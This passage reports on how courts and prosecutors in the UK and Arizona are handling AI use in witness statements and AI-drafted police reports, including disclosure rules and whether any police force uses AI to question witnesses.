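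Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* reports that the appeal judges encouraged lawyers on both sides of such a dispute to consider how the trial could offset any unfairness. A recording of the witness's first account would help because it lets a jury compare the later account with one given before the AI was involved, though it can't reverse any change in the witness's memory. An officer taking a second account should therefore ask whether the witness has discussed the event with other people or a chatbot. The Law Gazette reports that the judges called on police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to regulate AI in criminal proceedings.

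The Civil Justice Council has recommended that parties in civil cases declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). A declaration would let the other side know to ask for the drafts, but it wouldn't show which words the AI changed.

### AI-written police reports in Arizona

A court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, recently found such a declaration inadequate. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) describes a state trooper's report accusing a man of drunk driving. The report ended with a note that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations "in whole or in part", so he could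 not determine probable cause and released the man. Prosecutors can still pursue the case.

On 10 November 2026, Maricopa County prosecutors emailed police about AI-written narratives. According to the Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the prosecutors admitted they did not know exactly what judges expected but offered a template. In it, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

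This wording doesn't fit every tool. Axon's Draft One writes a first draft from body-camera audio, which is much more than correcting grammar. A standard sentence also can't give a judge the information Fenzel lacked about what the AI contributed to that particular report. The original recording and the first draft would show this much better.

In a second case, from Gilbert, an officer disclosed the use of Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, but mainly because the narrative contained too little evidence that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury. He allowed the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much of it the AI had written. The prosecutors' email was sent two days before the arrest, so it can't have been a response to this ruling.

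Other American prosecutors have been stricter. GeekWire reported that in 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance.

### Which police forces use AI to question witnesses

In Hertfordshire and in both Arizona cases, police used AI to write documents, not to interview anyone. ADA produces nothing until the interview is over, so it can't suggest questions to the officer.

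Milne and May say that chatbots could, in theory, free up officers' time by conducting first interviews, but they name no force that uses one. They also discuss software that would prompt officers to ask open questions during interviews, and simulated people, called EchoMind and Innsikt, with whom officers could practise. When police chiefs launched PoliceAI in June 2026, the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026) promoted faster case preparation, analysis of CCTV and protection of officers' welfare, but did not present automated witness interviews as one of the centre's main aims.

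No police force, in Britain or elsewhere, can be named with confidence as using AI to question witnesses in real cases. Forces that have adopted the Self-Administered Interview use a fixed form. An unpublicised pilot is still possible. Northumbria University recently published the first systematic map of AI in criminal justice in England and Wales, after its researchers found that nobody had collected the information in one place.
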